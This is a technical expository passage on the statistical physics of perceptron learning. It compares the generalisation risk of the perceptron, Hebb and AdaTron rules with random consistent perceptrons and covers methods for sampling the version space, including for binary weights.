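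Belcher and colleagues report that the large-p approximations are extremely good even when p and m are about 100. Buhot and colleagues tested the theory more precisely, though for the Bayes-optimal perceptron rather than the Gibbs learner. They derived a cost function whose minimum is this perceptron and found the minimum by gradient descent, using loads from 1 to 14 and at least seven sizes per load. They averaged each result over between 500 and 20,000 training sets. Extrapolated to infinite size, the risks agreed with the theory. At finite sizes they were slightly lower, by an amount proportional to 1/p.

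Buhot and colleagues attribute this difference to small systems having fewer possible inputs, so that the training set covers a larger share of them. But there are 2ᵖ possible inputs, so that share shrinks exponentially with p, too fast to explain a correction of order 1/p. A more likely reason is that a weight vector of fixed length has only p − 1 free parameters. Replacing p with p − 1 lowers a risk of 0.442p/m by 0.442/m, and the measured correction at large loads is also a constant divided by m.

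The two-weight case, arrows on a page, supports this explanation. With p = 2, the Gibbs learner's exact risk is 2/(3(m + 1)), which is about 0.667(p − 1)/m for large m. The theory for infinitely many weights therefore gives the constant to within about 7% even for two weights, provided one counts directions (p − 1) instead of weights (p).

The risk for an individual training set varies more than the average risk does. In the simulations, the standard deviation of the risk shrank only as 1/√p, so a small perceptron can easily do worse than the theoretical curve even though its average risk is lower than the curve.

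### From replica calculation to theorem

Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved this formula for the limit of s in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. Their proof covers a broad class of models in which each output depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. They also proved that the overlap between the teacher and a random draw from the posterior converges to the value that maximises the formula, when that value is unique. The components of the inputs must be independent, with mean zero, variance one and bounded third moments, but they needn't be normal.

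Their theorem assumes that the teacher's weights are independent draws from a common distribution, but the coordinates of a random point on a sphere aren't independent. This doesn't matter for perceptrons, because a vector of independent normal weights points in a uniformly random direction and its length doesn't affect the labels. V is therefore exactly the same in both models. With normal weights, their general expression reduces to the formula for s given above.

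The proof uses a continuous path of learning problems, indexed by t from 0 to 1, instead of replicas. At t = 0 the problem is the original perceptron problem. As t increases, the labels depend less on the weights, and the learner receives a more accurate noisy measurement of each weight separately. At t = 1 the problem has split into many problems with one unknown each, for which s is easy to compute. The change in s along the path is the sum of a known part and a remainder. Barbier and colleagues prove that the remainder vanishes if the overlap stays close to its average and the path is adjusted to follow that average. They keep the overlap close to its average by giving the learner extra information about the weights, too little to change s in the limit.

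The proof relies on teacher and student being interchangeable, so it doesn't cover a learner with the wrong reference measure. This hardly restricts the result for spherically symmetric inputs, because every teacher is then equally hard to learn. The theorem covers only the limit of large p, and the evidence for small perceptrons still comes from simulation.

### Networks with hidden layers

Physicists soon extended the calculation to networks with a few hidden units. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* covers such networks with noisy training data. The Gibbs learner's risk still depends only on the typical overlap between student and teacher, but the Bayes vote's risk generally also depends on q.

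Networks with many hidden units are much harder to analyse, and theory has only recently covered those whose layers are about as wide as the input. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) gives a replica theory for networks with several such layers. With enough data, the optimal student "specialises", meaning that its units align with particular units of the teacher. Shallow layers specialise first, and units within the same layer specialise at different loads. The theory also predicts inferior solutions that can attract training algorithms and make specialisation hard to reach.

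Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, study a teacher with d inputs and one layer of k hidden units, whose output is a real number with some noise. Instead of replicas, they work out how one hidden unit is learned given the effect of all the others. A unit with output weight v becomes learnable when

(m/d) v²/(noise variance + ε)

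exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function, where ε is now the mean squared error of the best possible prediction. As m grows, the units cross the threshold one after another in order of importance, and the overlap of each with its counterpart in the teacher jumps from zero to a positive value.

If the output weights fall off as a power of the unit's rank, with an exponent β above 1/2, the error is proportional to k_c d/m, where k_c is the number of units learnable so far. This resembles the perceptron's p/m, except that only the weights of learnable units count. While k_c is growing, the error falls more slowly than 1/m. For example, when β = 1, it falls as 1/√m until all the units are learnable, and as 1/m after that. With two hidden layers, the student learns nothing until m is of the order of d times the width of the first layer. At that scale, the first layer and the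 most important units of the second become learnable together and abruptly.

Nguyen and Barbier state their results for the best possible prediction, but the Gibbs learner's error follows from them. Given the data, the teacher's noiseless output and the output of a random draw from the posterior are independent and have the same variance around the optimal prediction, so the draw's mean squared error is exactly twice the optimum. For the perceptron, the squared distance also doubled, but the risk increased by a factor of √2 because it is proportional to distance.

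None of this is as rigorous as the perceptron theorem. Nguyen and Barbier assume that each student unit has little overlap with any teacher unit except its own counterpart, and they prove this assumption only when all output weights are equal. In simulations with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, samples from the posterior agreed with the predicted errors and overlaps. But the sampler started with the learnable units set to the teacher's values, so the simulations support the predicted error of a posterior sample but did not test whether a learner starting from random weights could find one.

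## What the perceptron rule achieves compared with a random consistent perceptron

The learning curve in the previous section describes a random member of the version space, but the usual training methods do not choose at random. One of the oldest is the perceptron rule, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. If any perceptron fits the training data, the rule finds one, but it can reach only a small part of the version space. With few examples per weight, the perceptrons in that part generalise better than the average member of the version space.

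### How the rule reaches the version space

We write z = yx for the product of an input x and its label y. A perceptron with weights w classifies the example correctly if and only if w·z > 0.

1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Go through the examples in order. If w·z ≤ 0, add z to w. Otherwise leave w alone.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass brings no corrections.

A correction raises w·z for the example that triggered it, but it can spoil others that were right before. In 1962 Novikoff proved that the corrections must nevertheless come to an end, a result that *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) describes as probably one of the first in learning theory to use the notion of a margin. The proof is short, and *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) sets it out in much this form. Suppose that no example is longer than B, and that some weight vector w* of length one satisfies w*·z ≥ κ for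 every example, where κ is greater than zero. Each correction then raises w·w* by at least κ. It also raises the squared length of w by at most B², because

|w + z|² = |w|² + 2w·z + |z|²,

and the middle term is never positive when a correction is due. After T corrections,

Tκ ≤ w·w* ≤ |w| ≤ B√T,

so T is at most (B/κ)². The rule therefore stops, and it stops only when every example is right.

The bound is tightest if w* is the maximum-margin perceptron. For 100 weights and 1,000 unstructured examples, the inputs have a length of about 10 and the largest margin is about 0.1. The bound is then about 10,000 corrections, or ten per example.

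The number of corrections also bounds the risk of the perceptron that the rule returns. Suppose one of m + 1 random examples is left out at random and the rule trains on the rest. If the missing example would never have triggered a correction, leaving it out changes nothing, and the final perceptron classifies it correctly. The perceptron can therefore misclassify the missing example only if it would have triggered a correction, and at most (B/κ)² of the m + 1 examples would. The expected risk is thus at most the average of (B/κ)²/(m + 1). *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) proves a bound of the same order that holds with high probability, without the extra logarithmic factor from earlier arguments.

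Neither bound depends on the number of weights, which makes them attractive for data with a wide margin. On unstructured inputs, both are vacuous. At large loads (B/κ)² is about pα², and dividing by m = αp gives about α, which is greater than 1 and so doesn't constrain a probability. For these inputs we have to look at where in the version space the perceptron rule stops.

### A thin slice of the version space

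Starting from zero, the rule only adds examples, so the final w is a sum of the z's, each counted as often as it triggered a correction. If there are fewer examples than weights, w lies in the m-dimensional subspace that the examples span, which has measure zero within the version space. The rule has one possible result for each fixed order of examples, so m examples give at most m! results. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) states more generally that the surface the rule finds depends heavily on the order of the examples and on the starting weights.

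The perceptron rule has an advantage because it keeps w in the span of the training examples. The data constrain only the part of w in that span, since any part at right angles to all the examples changes none of their outputs. When p is large and the load α is below one, a fraction α of a random consistent perceptron's squared length lies in the span. The rest points in a random direction unrelated to the teacher and only disturbs predictions on new inputs. Removing this part multiplies the student's overlap with the teacher by 1/√α. At a load of 0.1, this raises the overlap from 0.06 to 0.20 and lowers the risk from 48% to 44%.

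The starting weights matter for the same reason. Corrections can't change the part of them that lies outside the span of the training inputs, so a long random starting vector would leave the student with much the same useless component as a randomly chosen consistent perceptron.

Within the span, the rule stops at the first consistent point it reaches. For example, with two weights, let the labelled examples z be (1, 0) and (0.6, −0.8), which are unit vectors at 0° and −53.13°. The consistent weight vectors are less than 90° from both, so they lie between −90° and 36.87°. If (1, 0) comes first, the rule adds it to the zero vector and gets a vector at 0°, which already fits the other example, so training stops. In the other order it stops at −53.13°, so these are the only two directions the rule can return.

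If the teacher is equally likely to be anywhere on the consistent arc, and test inputs are equally likely to come from every direction, the expected risks are as follows.

| Choice of perceptron | Direction | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron rule | 0° or −53.13° | 0.207 |
| Random consistent | anywhere on the arc | 0.235 |
| Midpoint of the arc | −26.57° | 0.176 |

The rule does better than a random draw here because both of its possible results lie well inside the arc. Whether they do depends on the angle between the two examples. If the examples are 80° apart, the arc is 100° wide and the rule stops only 10° from one end, with an expected risk of 0.228, compared with 0.185 for a random draw. If they are more than 90° apart, the rule has to add both, and for examples of equal length it lands exactly on the midpoint. Averaged over all pairs of random examples of equal length, the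 expected risk is 3/16, or 0.188, for the rule, 0.222 for the random draw and 0.167 for the midpoint.

So the bias can go either way even with two weights, and we can't infer its direction in a perceptron with hundreds of weights from this case because the geometry is too different. Most of an arc is far from its ends, but nearly all the volume of a convex region in many dimensions is close to its boundary. A student that has only just entered the version space is therefore unusual in the plane, whereas in high dimensions a random consistent student is also close to the boundary.

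### Few examples per weight

The Hebb rule is a simpler way to train a large perceptron than the perceptron rule. It adds up all the labelled examples once, w = Σz, whether or not the student gets them right. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, present the perceptron rule as the Hebb rule with two small changes: it adds an example only if the student currently gets it wrong, and it keeps passing through the examples until no errors remain.

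The risk of the Hebb rule follows from splitting each example into a part along the teacher's arrow and a part at right angles to it. The label makes every part along the teacher positive, with an average of √(2/π), or 0.80, for inputs with components of variance one. After m examples these parts add up to 0.80m. The parts at right angles have random directions, so they form a random walk of m steps, each about √p long, and the walk ends about √(mp) from its start. The ratio of the two lengths is the tangent of the angle between student and teacher, and therefore

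risk = (1/π) arctan √(π/(2α)).

The Hebb rule doesn't generally fit its training data. Schietse (1996), in *Towards Bayesian learning for the perceptron*, quotes a formula for the rule's training error, which gives the third column of this table.

| Load α | Hebb rule, risk | Hebb rule, training error | Random consistent perceptron, risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.421 | below 0.001 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.068 | 0.338 |
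| 2 | 0.231 | 0.087 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.089 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.079 | 0.062 |

Up to a load of about 2.3, the Hebb rule has a lower risk than a random consistent perceptron, even though at a load of 2 it misclassifies almost 9% of its training examples. For very small loads it matches the Bayes vote. Both have an overlap with the teacher of about √(2α/π), compared with only 2α/π for a random consistent student. With so little data, keeping random components out of the weights reduces the risk more than fitting every example does.

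The perceptron rule shares this advantage. When m is much smaller than p, the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so a correction fixes the example that triggered it and hardly affects the rest. During the first pass, the student classifies each new example almost at random, so about half of the examples trigger a correction. After that pass, the student is a Hebb student that has used half of the data, with an overlap of √(α/π). Later passes add more of the remaining examples until none is misclassified. When the rule stops, it has used between half and all of the examples, so its overlap is between √(α/π) and √(2α/π).

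At a load of 0.1, this gives the perceptron rule a risk between about 42% and 44%. The random consistent perceptron has a risk of 48%, which is less than half as far below the level of guessing. This estimate holds only for small loads and unstructured inputs. Under those conditions, the theoretical curve for a random draw overestimates the risk of the perceptron rule when the rule starts from zero.

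Structure in the inputs can affect how fast a rule learns. Belcher and colleagues calculated the learning curve of the Hebb rule for inputs that form two Gaussian clusters, one for each label, and checked it against simulations averaged over 100 runs. The risk approached its minimum much faster when the clusters were far apart. In some cases the rule needed orders of magnitude fewer examples than the late-stage law based on the number of weights would predict.

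### Many examples per weight

At large loads the order reverses, and the Hebb rule does worse than a random consistent perceptron. Its random walk keeps growing, so its risk falls only as 0.40/√α, compared with 0.625/α for the random consistent perceptron. The perceptron rule avoids this slow decline because it keeps correcting until it classifies every training example correctly. Barkai, Seung and Sompolinsky state in *On-line Learning of Dichotomies* that the risk of any algorithm that does this falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

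This settles the power of α but not the constant in front of it. Horner and Kühn also give a 1/α law for perceptron learning and say that the prefactor depends on further details. The value they quote is the average over the version space, which is the value for a random draw. That calculation doesn't take into account where the rule stops, so we can't use it to determine whether the rule does better or worse than 0.625/α.

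### One pass through the data

Much more theory exists for learners that see each example once and then discard it, a setting physicists call on-line learning. Every example is new to the student when it arrives, so the chance of a correction equals the current risk, and simple differential equations can describe the student's progress.

The plain perceptron rule does badly here. For inputs of length one, and with weights measured in units of √p, let a be the part of the student's weight vector along the teacher and b the part at right angles to it. Late in training, the angle between student and teacher is θ ≈ b/a. Mistakes then happen with probability θ/π, and only on inputs close to the teacher's dividing surface. Each of them adds a random sideways step, which lengthens b, but on average it also pulls the student back towards the teacher. These effects balance when b is 1/√(2π), or about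 0.40, and it stays there. Meanwhile a grows, but slowly. The inputs on which the student errs lie so near the teacher's surface that each contributes an amount proportional to θ, and since mistakes are also rare in proportion to θ,

da/dα = θ²/(2√(2π)) = b²/(2√(2π) a²).

Therefore, a grows as the cube root of α and the risk falls as 0.28/α^(1/3). The constant comes from a formula in *Generalization ability of a perceptron with non-monotonic transfer function*, by Inoue, Nishimori and Kabashima, in the limit where their model becomes an ordinary perceptron. Reducing the risk to 1% this way takes about 21,500 examples per weight.

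Barkai and colleagues trace the slowness to the size of the corrections relative to the weights. Every correction has the same length, so its relative effect shrinks only as fast as the weights grow. They therefore rescaled the weights to length one after each step and set the relative size of the corrections, the learning rate η, by hand. A constant η leaves a permanent risk of about 0.13η, because the corrections keep knocking the student about. If η shrinks more slowly than 1/α, the risk shrinks at the same rate as η. If η shrinks faster than 1/α, the student freezes before it has learned the rule. In between, with η = c√(2π)/α and c greater than one, the risk is

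c²/(π(c − 1)α).

This is smallest at c = 2, where it equals 4/(πα), or about 1.27/α. Simulations with 50 weights agreed closely with the prediction.

| Method | Risk at large load | Examples per weight for a risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron rule, one pass, fixed corrections | 0.28/α^(1/3) | 21,500 |
| Hebb rule | 0.40/√α | 1,600 |
| AdaTron rule, one pass | 1.5/α | 150 |
| Perceptron rule, one pass, best learning rate | 1.27/α | 127 |
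| Random consistent perceptron | 0.625/α | 62 |

The AdaTron rule in the table also corrects the student only after a mistake, but by an amount proportional to how far the weighted sum was on the wrong side of zero, so its corrections shrink as the student improves. Inoue and colleagues report that the constant falls from 1.5 to 1.33 with the best choice of the final weight length.

With a good learning rate, a student that stores no examples needs only about twice as many examples as a random consistent one. But choosing the best c requires knowing the input distribution, and the schedule fails when some labels are wrong. When Barkai and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random, with inputs not centred on zero, the ordinary rule settled at a risk of about 0.32, although the teacher's weights would have given 0.20. A modified rule that subtracts a suitable vector from each input before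 the correction reached 0.20, with the excess risk falling as 1/√α.

### Adding noise to the corrections

A small change to the perceptron rule brings its result much closer to a random draw from the version space. In *A multifractal phase-space analysis of perceptrons with biased patterns*, Berg and Engel (1997) needed typical members of the version space to check a replica calculation by simulation, but the space was far too small to find by drawing weights at random. They instead ran the perceptron rule from zero weights and, at every correction, added a random vector with independent Gaussian components as well as the example.

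The noise gives the student a component outside the span of the examples, which the plain rule never has. It also makes the result vary between runs even when the order of the examples is fixed. The rule still reaches the version space when the noise is large, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another and to the examples. They therefore add up more slowly than the contributions of the examples, which reinforce each other.

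The convergence proof still works on average. The noise has mean zero, so it drops out of the expected value of w·w*. It adds a fixed amount to the expected squared length of w at each correction, which raises the limit on the expected number of corrections but keeps it finite. Berg and Engel used noise with a standard deviation of 4.8γ and corrections of size 2γ, where γ is their symbol for the load. If both figures are sizes per weight, the limit is 1 + 2.4², or about 6.8, times as large as it is without noise. They found that the noise slowed convergence.

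Their simulations used 200 weights, averaged over 200 sets of examples, and measured the student's overlap with the teacher and its risk at loads up to about 10. The two labels were equally common in one series, and one label made up 75% or 87.5% of the examples in two others. With such a skew, a student learns the proportion of labels from very few examples, so the risk starts at 0.375 or 0.219 instead of 0.5. The results agreed very well with the theory for a random consistent student, apart from visible finite-size effects when the skew was large. Varying the amount of noise between 2γ and 10γ hardly mattered.

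This is good evidence that the randomised rule has the right average risk. It is weaker evidence that the rule samples the version space uniformly, because a wrong distribution can still give the right two averages. At very low loads, even the averages should differ. By the same reasoning as for the plain rule, noise of this strength divides the overlap by about 2.6, but the overlap still shrinks only as √α, while a random draw's overlap shrinks as α. At a load of 0.01, the randomised rule should have a risk of about 49%, compared with 49.8% for a random draw, and a gap that small would be hard to see on a learning curve.

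Berg and Engel did not plot a curve for the plain rule. They say only that the noise gives "more reliable results for the generalisation error", which suggests that the match with theory was worse without it. The method is still used in teaching. In a 2024 course exercise, Rosenow and Kühn have students add a random contribution to each correction, with at most 100 weights, and compare the resulting risk with 0.625/α.

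### Shuffling the examples

Running the perceptron rule on the same examples in different orders can also give varied results. Herbrich and Graepel, in *Large Scale Bayes Point Machines*, used this to approximate the centre of the version space, which they call the Bayes point. They shuffled the training set and ran the plain rule to convergence several times, then averaged the resulting perceptrons. In the two-weight example above, averaging the two possible results gives an arrow at −26.57°, the exact midpoint of the arc.

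The perceptrons took as inputs all products of up to five pixel values, rather than just the raw pixels. For images of 784 pixels, that makes about 2.5 trillion weights, far too many to store. But the perceptron rule changes the weights only by adding training examples to them, so it is enough to record how often each example has been added. The weighted sum for a new image can then be computed from these counts and the image's similarity to each training image, which a simple formula gives.

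A search for the centre can be limited to the span without missing it, as Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell (2001) prove in *Bayes Point Machines* for a uniform reference measure. If a weight vector fits the data, so does its mirror image, which has the part outside the span reversed. These outside parts cancel in the average, so the centre lies in the span.

Herbrich and Graepel also compared individual perceptrons trained on shuffled data with perceptrons from a slow sampler designed to draw uniformly from the version space. They produced 1,000 of each from 188 MNIST images of two handwritten digits and tested them on another 453. The quantiles of the two sets of test errors formed a nearly straight line when plotted against each other. Herbrich and Graepel concluded that shuffling gives "the same generalisation error distribution" as the sampler.

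A straight line means only that the two distributions have the same shape; one may still be shifted or stretched relative to the other. In the 2001 paper, the three researchers called the distributions only "similar", differing by an additive and a multiplicative constant. Judging by the scales of the plots, the stretch was considerable, with errors of up to about 10% for the shuffled perceptrons and up to between 5% and 6% for the sampler's. Some single runs of the rule were therefore much worse than almost anything the sampler produced. Both methods also write the weights as a sum of training examples, so the comparison leaves out the random component that a draw from the whole version space would have. It covers only one training-set size and one pair of digits.

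Herbrich and Graepel trained averaged perceptrons on all 60,000 MNIST training images, with ten runs of the rule for each of the ten digits. The error on 10,000 other images was 1.46%, close to the 1.4% of a support vector machine with the same inputs. The size of the averaged output also indicated how reliable each answer was. When they set aside the 10% of test images with the smallest outputs, the error on the rest fell to 0.11%.

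This success doesn't require the single runs to be uniform samples. With few examples per weight, each run leaves out some examples, and the order determines which ones. Averaging over many orders gives all the examples roughly equal weight, and the result is close to the Hebb student, which at low loads is as good as the Bayes vote. Herbrich and Graepel left open how closely the errors of the perceptrons found by shuffling are related to those of random members of the version space.

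## Sampling the version space uniformly, and where that is intractable

Noisy or reshuffled runs of the perceptron rule resemble random draws in some respects, but they are not guaranteed to sample the version space uniformly. Better samplers exist for perceptrons with real weights. When the weights can only be +1 or −1, uniform sampling appears to be intractable, and the perceptrons that algorithms do find differ from typical members of the version space.

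### Guess and check

The simplest sampler draws hypotheses from the reference measure until one fits all the training examples. That hypothesis is an exact Gibbs draw. Each attempt succeeds with probability V, the measure of the version space, so for a fixed training set the expected number of attempts is 1/V.

If the teacher also comes from the reference measure, we can average this cost exactly. The teacher lands in cell c, the set of hypotheses that give one particular labelling of the inputs, with probability μ(c), and the expected number of attempts is then 1/μ(c). The product is 1 for every cell, so the average cost is simply the number of cells. For a perceptron with p weights and m inputs in general position, Cover showed in 1965 that this number is

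2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, p−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The formula gives 2ᵐ when m is at most p, so each extra example doubles the average number of attempts. With 20 weights, 20 examples take about a million attempts on average, and 40 examples take 2³⁹, or 550 billion. For much larger training sets, the growth slows to mᵖ⁻¹. With 100 weights, doubling a large training set still multiplies the average number of attempts by about 2⁹⁹.

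Rare teachers with tiny cells raise this average. With 100 weights and 100 examples, the average is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, while the replica formula for the volume gives about 10²⁶ for a typical teacher, and both are too large to be feasible.

### Moving about inside the version space

Guess-and-check has to find the version space again for every sample. The perceptron rule quickly finds one hypothesis in the version space, and a sampler can start there and move around without leaving the space. Berg and Engel mention two such methods, a random walk and a billiard. They also mention a third method, in which each training run includes a few random patterns in addition to the examples, so the results vary between runs.

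On each turn, the random walk proposes a small random change to the weights. It accepts the change if the new weights still fit every example, and otherwise stays where it is. A step from one point to another is as likely as the reverse step, so a uniform distribution stays uniform. Turns when the walk stays put must also count as samples, because otherwise points near the boundary, where it rejects more proposals, would appear too rarely.

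The walk also has to reach every part of the version space in reasonable time. When the weights are real numbers, the version space is convex, so it has no separate regions joined by narrow passages that could trap a walk in one region. Around 1990, Dyer, Frieze and Kannan proved that a random walk can sample almost uniformly from a convex body in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the dimension, provided one first rescales the body so that it isn't too long and thin. To apply this to a perceptron, one limits the weight vector's length to at most one and keeps only the direction of each sample. The number of steps depends on the dimension and shape of the version space but not directly on V.

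The billiard replaces random steps with a point that moves in a straight line and bounces off walls. Each training example z (the input times its label) adds a wall where w·z = 0. A point at w with velocity v reaches this wall after time −(w·z)/(v·z), if v·z is negative. The program computes this time for every example, moves the point to the first wall it meets and reverses the part of v perpendicular to that wall. The limit on the length of w adds one curved wall. The method has no step size to tune and rejects no moves.

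For the arrows on a page, the equivalent is an arrow that sweeps back and forth across the consistent arc at constant speed, so it spends equal time at every degree. In more dimensions, points recorded at equal time intervals are uniform only if the path eventually covers the whole space evenly, which isn't certain for every shape and starting direction. On a rectangular table, for example, a ball that starts out moving parallel to one side retraces a single line forever.

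### Sampling by diffusion

A newer method works like the diffusion models that generate images, which turn noise into a sample step by step. Straziota, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative diffusion for perceptron problems*, apply it to perceptrons. Suppose w* is a uniform draw from the version space, and that at time t we have a noisy measurement of it,

h = t w* + √t g,

where the components of g are independent standard normal variables. At first h contains almost no information about w*, but as t grows the signal outweighs the noise.

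The sampler produces h without having a w* to measure. It starts from h = 0 and, at each time step, adds a little fresh noise and the current best estimate of w* multiplied by the length of the step. This estimate is the average of the perceptrons in the version space, weighted by how well each agrees with h so far. The resulting h provably has the same distribution as a noisy measurement of a w* drawn uniformly from the version space. Late in the process, the estimate settles on a single perceptron, which is the sample.

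Computing the average at every step is the hard part. Straziota and colleagues use approximate message passing, which repeatedly updates estimates of each weight and each example's weighted sum until they are consistent with one another. For large perceptrons with unstructured inputs, researchers conjecture that no efficient method computes the average better. But message passing generally fails on correlated inputs, so the method isn't a general-purpose sampler.

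Straziota and colleagues used the replica method to calculate a function of the overlap between w* and a random weight vector compatible with h. The function's highest peak gives the true overlap. Message passing starts at low overlap and follows the first peak it reaches, so the sampler fails if a higher peak appears at a larger overlap.

They tested the method on a problem harder than the ordinary perceptron. The labels were coin tosses, and an example could lie on the wrong side of the dividing surface by up to a set distance. Each example rules out less than half of the sphere, and the remaining region need not be convex. Uniform sampling still worked for most of the settings in which replica symmetry holds, so convexity helps but is not necessary. Sampling failed once the region broke into separate pieces, and in some cases slightly earlier. Where it worked, the distances of the examples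 from the dividing surface closely followed the predicted distribution. This is good evidence of uniformity, although it checks only one property of the samples. The limits of the method are replica predictions and have not been proved.

### A jump to perfect generalisation

If every weight is +1 or −1, there are 2ᵖ hypotheses, and specifying the teacher takes p bits. A label carries at most one bit, so no learner can identify the teacher from fewer than p examples. It needs more than p because labels become more predictable as the version space shrinks. For large p, the logarithm of the number of consistent hypotheses, divided by p, starts at ln 2 and reaches zero at a load of about 1.245. The Gibbs learner's risk is about 0.26 just below this load, where there are still exponentially many consistent hypotheses, and drops to zero just above it.

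*Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) gives a critical load of 1.245, while Barbier and colleagues give 1.249. Both figures come from the same replica formula, which Barbier and colleagues proved but evaluated numerically without bounding the error. The formula's two competing solutions are equally good at a load of 1.2447, so 1.245 is the better figure. The theorem of Barbier and colleagues shows that the share of wrong weights in a random draw tends to zero above this load, which is slightly weaker than every weight being right.

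Known efficient algorithms need more examples than it takes to determine the teacher. Barbier and colleagues calculated that message passing, starting with no information about the teacher, gets stuck at an inferior solution until the load reaches about 1.493. For 10,000 weights, that means about 2,500 extra examples. They knew of no efficient algorithm that succeeds below that load and tended to think that none exists.

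Below 1.245, message passing predicts as well as the Bayes vote. It can therefore estimate the average prediction of the hypotheses in the version space for a new input, but it may not be able to draw one of those hypotheses at random.

### Typical members are isolated

Drawing a member is hard partly because so few consistent hypotheses lie close to the teacher. If a share δ of the p weights differ from the teacher's, the risk is about (2/π)√δ when δ is small, so the probability of fitting αp examples is about exp(−(2/π)αp√δ). About exp(pH(δ)) hypotheses differ from the teacher by this share, where H is the binary entropy in natural logarithms. As δ shrinks, H(δ) falls roughly in proportion to δ ln(1/δ), which is much faster than √δ. At any positive load α, the expected number of consistent hypotheses very close to the teacher, excluding the teacher itself, therefore tends to zero as p grows.

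At a load of 1, the crossover occurs at a δ of about 1.8%. With 10,000 weights, the nearest other hypothesis that fits the data typically differs from the teacher in at least about 170 weights. Since a Gibbs student is interchangeable with the teacher, a typical student is isolated too.

A random walk that changes a few weights at a time can't leave an isolated hypothesis. Changing 200 weights at once doesn't help, because almost every such change leads to a hypothesis that misclassifies some training examples.

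Isolation is much harder to prove when the labels are coin tosses rather than a teacher's. Physicists had long predicted it in this case, and Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved it for every positive load. For all but a vanishing share of the consistent hypotheses, every other consistent hypothesis differs in more than some fixed fraction of the p weights. Gong and Li attribute this to roughly √p examples that lie so close to the dividing surface that changing a single weight may push them across. The changed hypothesis is consistent only if all of them stay on the right side.

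### Algorithms find rare dense clusters

Simple learning rules nevertheless find consistent binary weights at substantial loads. Baldassi and colleagues started from weights found this way, changed one at a time, and kept each change only if the weights still fitted every example. This walk covered a distance proportional to p, so the hypotheses found by the learning rules were not isolated.

In a replica calculation, they then counted each consistent hypothesis more heavily the more others lay near it. This revealed regions where almost every setting of the weights near the centre fits the training data. These regions make up an exponentially small share of the version space, so they do not show up in a uniform average.

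Hypotheses in the dense regions also generalise better than typical ones. In the teacher–student setting, Baldassi and colleagues measured the risk of one simple learning rule with 10,001 weights, averaging over 100 samples at each load. The rule's risk was lower than the Gibbs learner's and close to the risk calculated for dense regions. These hypotheses probably do better for a reason similar to the one that favours the centre of the version space in perceptrons with real weights, since a hypothesis with consistent neighbours in every direction is close to the average of many hypotheses.

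They found a similar pattern in a multi-layer network with about ten million binary weights, which reached an error of 1.25% on MNIST. The test error rose as they moved away from the trained weights through other settings that fitted the data.

For binary perceptrons, the uniform average correctly describes typical consistent hypotheses but poorly predicts what algorithms achieve. At low loads, it overestimates the risk of the hypotheses that algorithms find. Between the critical load of 1.245 and about 1.5, the Gibbs learner has zero risk, but the algorithms struggle to find any consistent hypothesis.

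Part of this picture is now proved for coin-toss labels. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, proved that an algorithm whose output hardly changes when the inputs change very slightly finds an isolated hypothesis with probability at most about 0.842. If the algorithm almost always finds a consistent hypothesis, that hypothesis is almost never isolated. The proof relies on the fact that, after a small change in the data, the probability that exactly one consistent hypothesis lies near a previously isolated one can't be close to 1, as there may be none or several.

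Together with Gong and Li's theorem, this rules out uniform sampling by stable algorithms. A uniform sampler would return an isolated hypothesis with probability close to 1, well above the limit of 0.842. The result does not cover unstable algorithms or labels from a teacher. Gong and colleagues note that one early algorithm, which works at loads below 0.005, is known to be stable, and they expect several newer ones to be stable too.

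Less is proved about the rare clusters. Gong and colleagues report that Abbe, Li and Sly proved that at low loads there is almost certainly a connected cluster of nearly the greatest possible width, and that an efficient algorithm can find it. At higher loads, the evidence comes from replica calculations and simulations.

### Changing the target distribution

Straziota and colleagues reach the same conclusion for binary weights. Under the uniform distribution, the function that guides their sampler has a second peak at an overlap of 1, at every positive load and every time after the start. This peak reflects the isolation of typical hypotheses. It eventually becomes the higher of the two, but message passing does not find it.

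They therefore propose a different target distribution, which weights each consistent hypothesis by the product of s^(1/T) over all the examples. Here T is a constant, and s is an example's weighted sum times its label, divided by √p, so s is positive when the perceptron classifies the example correctly and small when the example lies near the dividing surface. In their notation, the potential is U(s) = −log s. They used T = 0.5, which makes the weight the product of s² and so makes hypotheses with examples very close to the surface unlikely.

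A rough count shows why this works only if T is below 1. An example is within reach of a single changed weight if s is less than about 1/√p. With the new weighting, the density of s near zero is proportional to s^(1/T), so the number of such examples is of order

p × (1/√p)^(1 + 1/T) = p^((1 − 1/T)/2).

This number grows with p when T is above 1, and hypotheses stay isolated. It shrinks to zero when T is below 1, so the examples that cause the isolation disappear. Straziota and colleagues derive the same condition from a replica calculation, and show that no potential that stays finite at s = 0 removes the second peak.

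With T = 0.5, they predict that diffusion can sample from the new distribution up to a load of about 0.65. Existing heuristics find consistent hypotheses at somewhat higher loads, but nobody knows what distribution they sample from. In *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron*, Zhang and Li (2026) let the weights take any value between −1 and 1 and maximise a random linear function of them while keeping every example on the correct side with a margin. They freeze the weights that reach +1 or −1, lower the margin and repeat, and round the last few weights separately. The table compares the loads these methods reach when the labels are coin tosses.

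| Result for coin-toss labels | Load | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An efficient algorithm finds a consistent hypothesis | 0.327 | Proof |
| Repeated linear programming finds one | 0.60 | Numerical solution of a proved formula |
| Diffusion samples from the altered distribution | 0.65 | Replica calculation, with simulation at a load of 0.3 |
| Message-passing heuristics find one | 0.74 | Simulation |
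| Consistent hypotheses exist | 0.833 | Computer-assisted proof |

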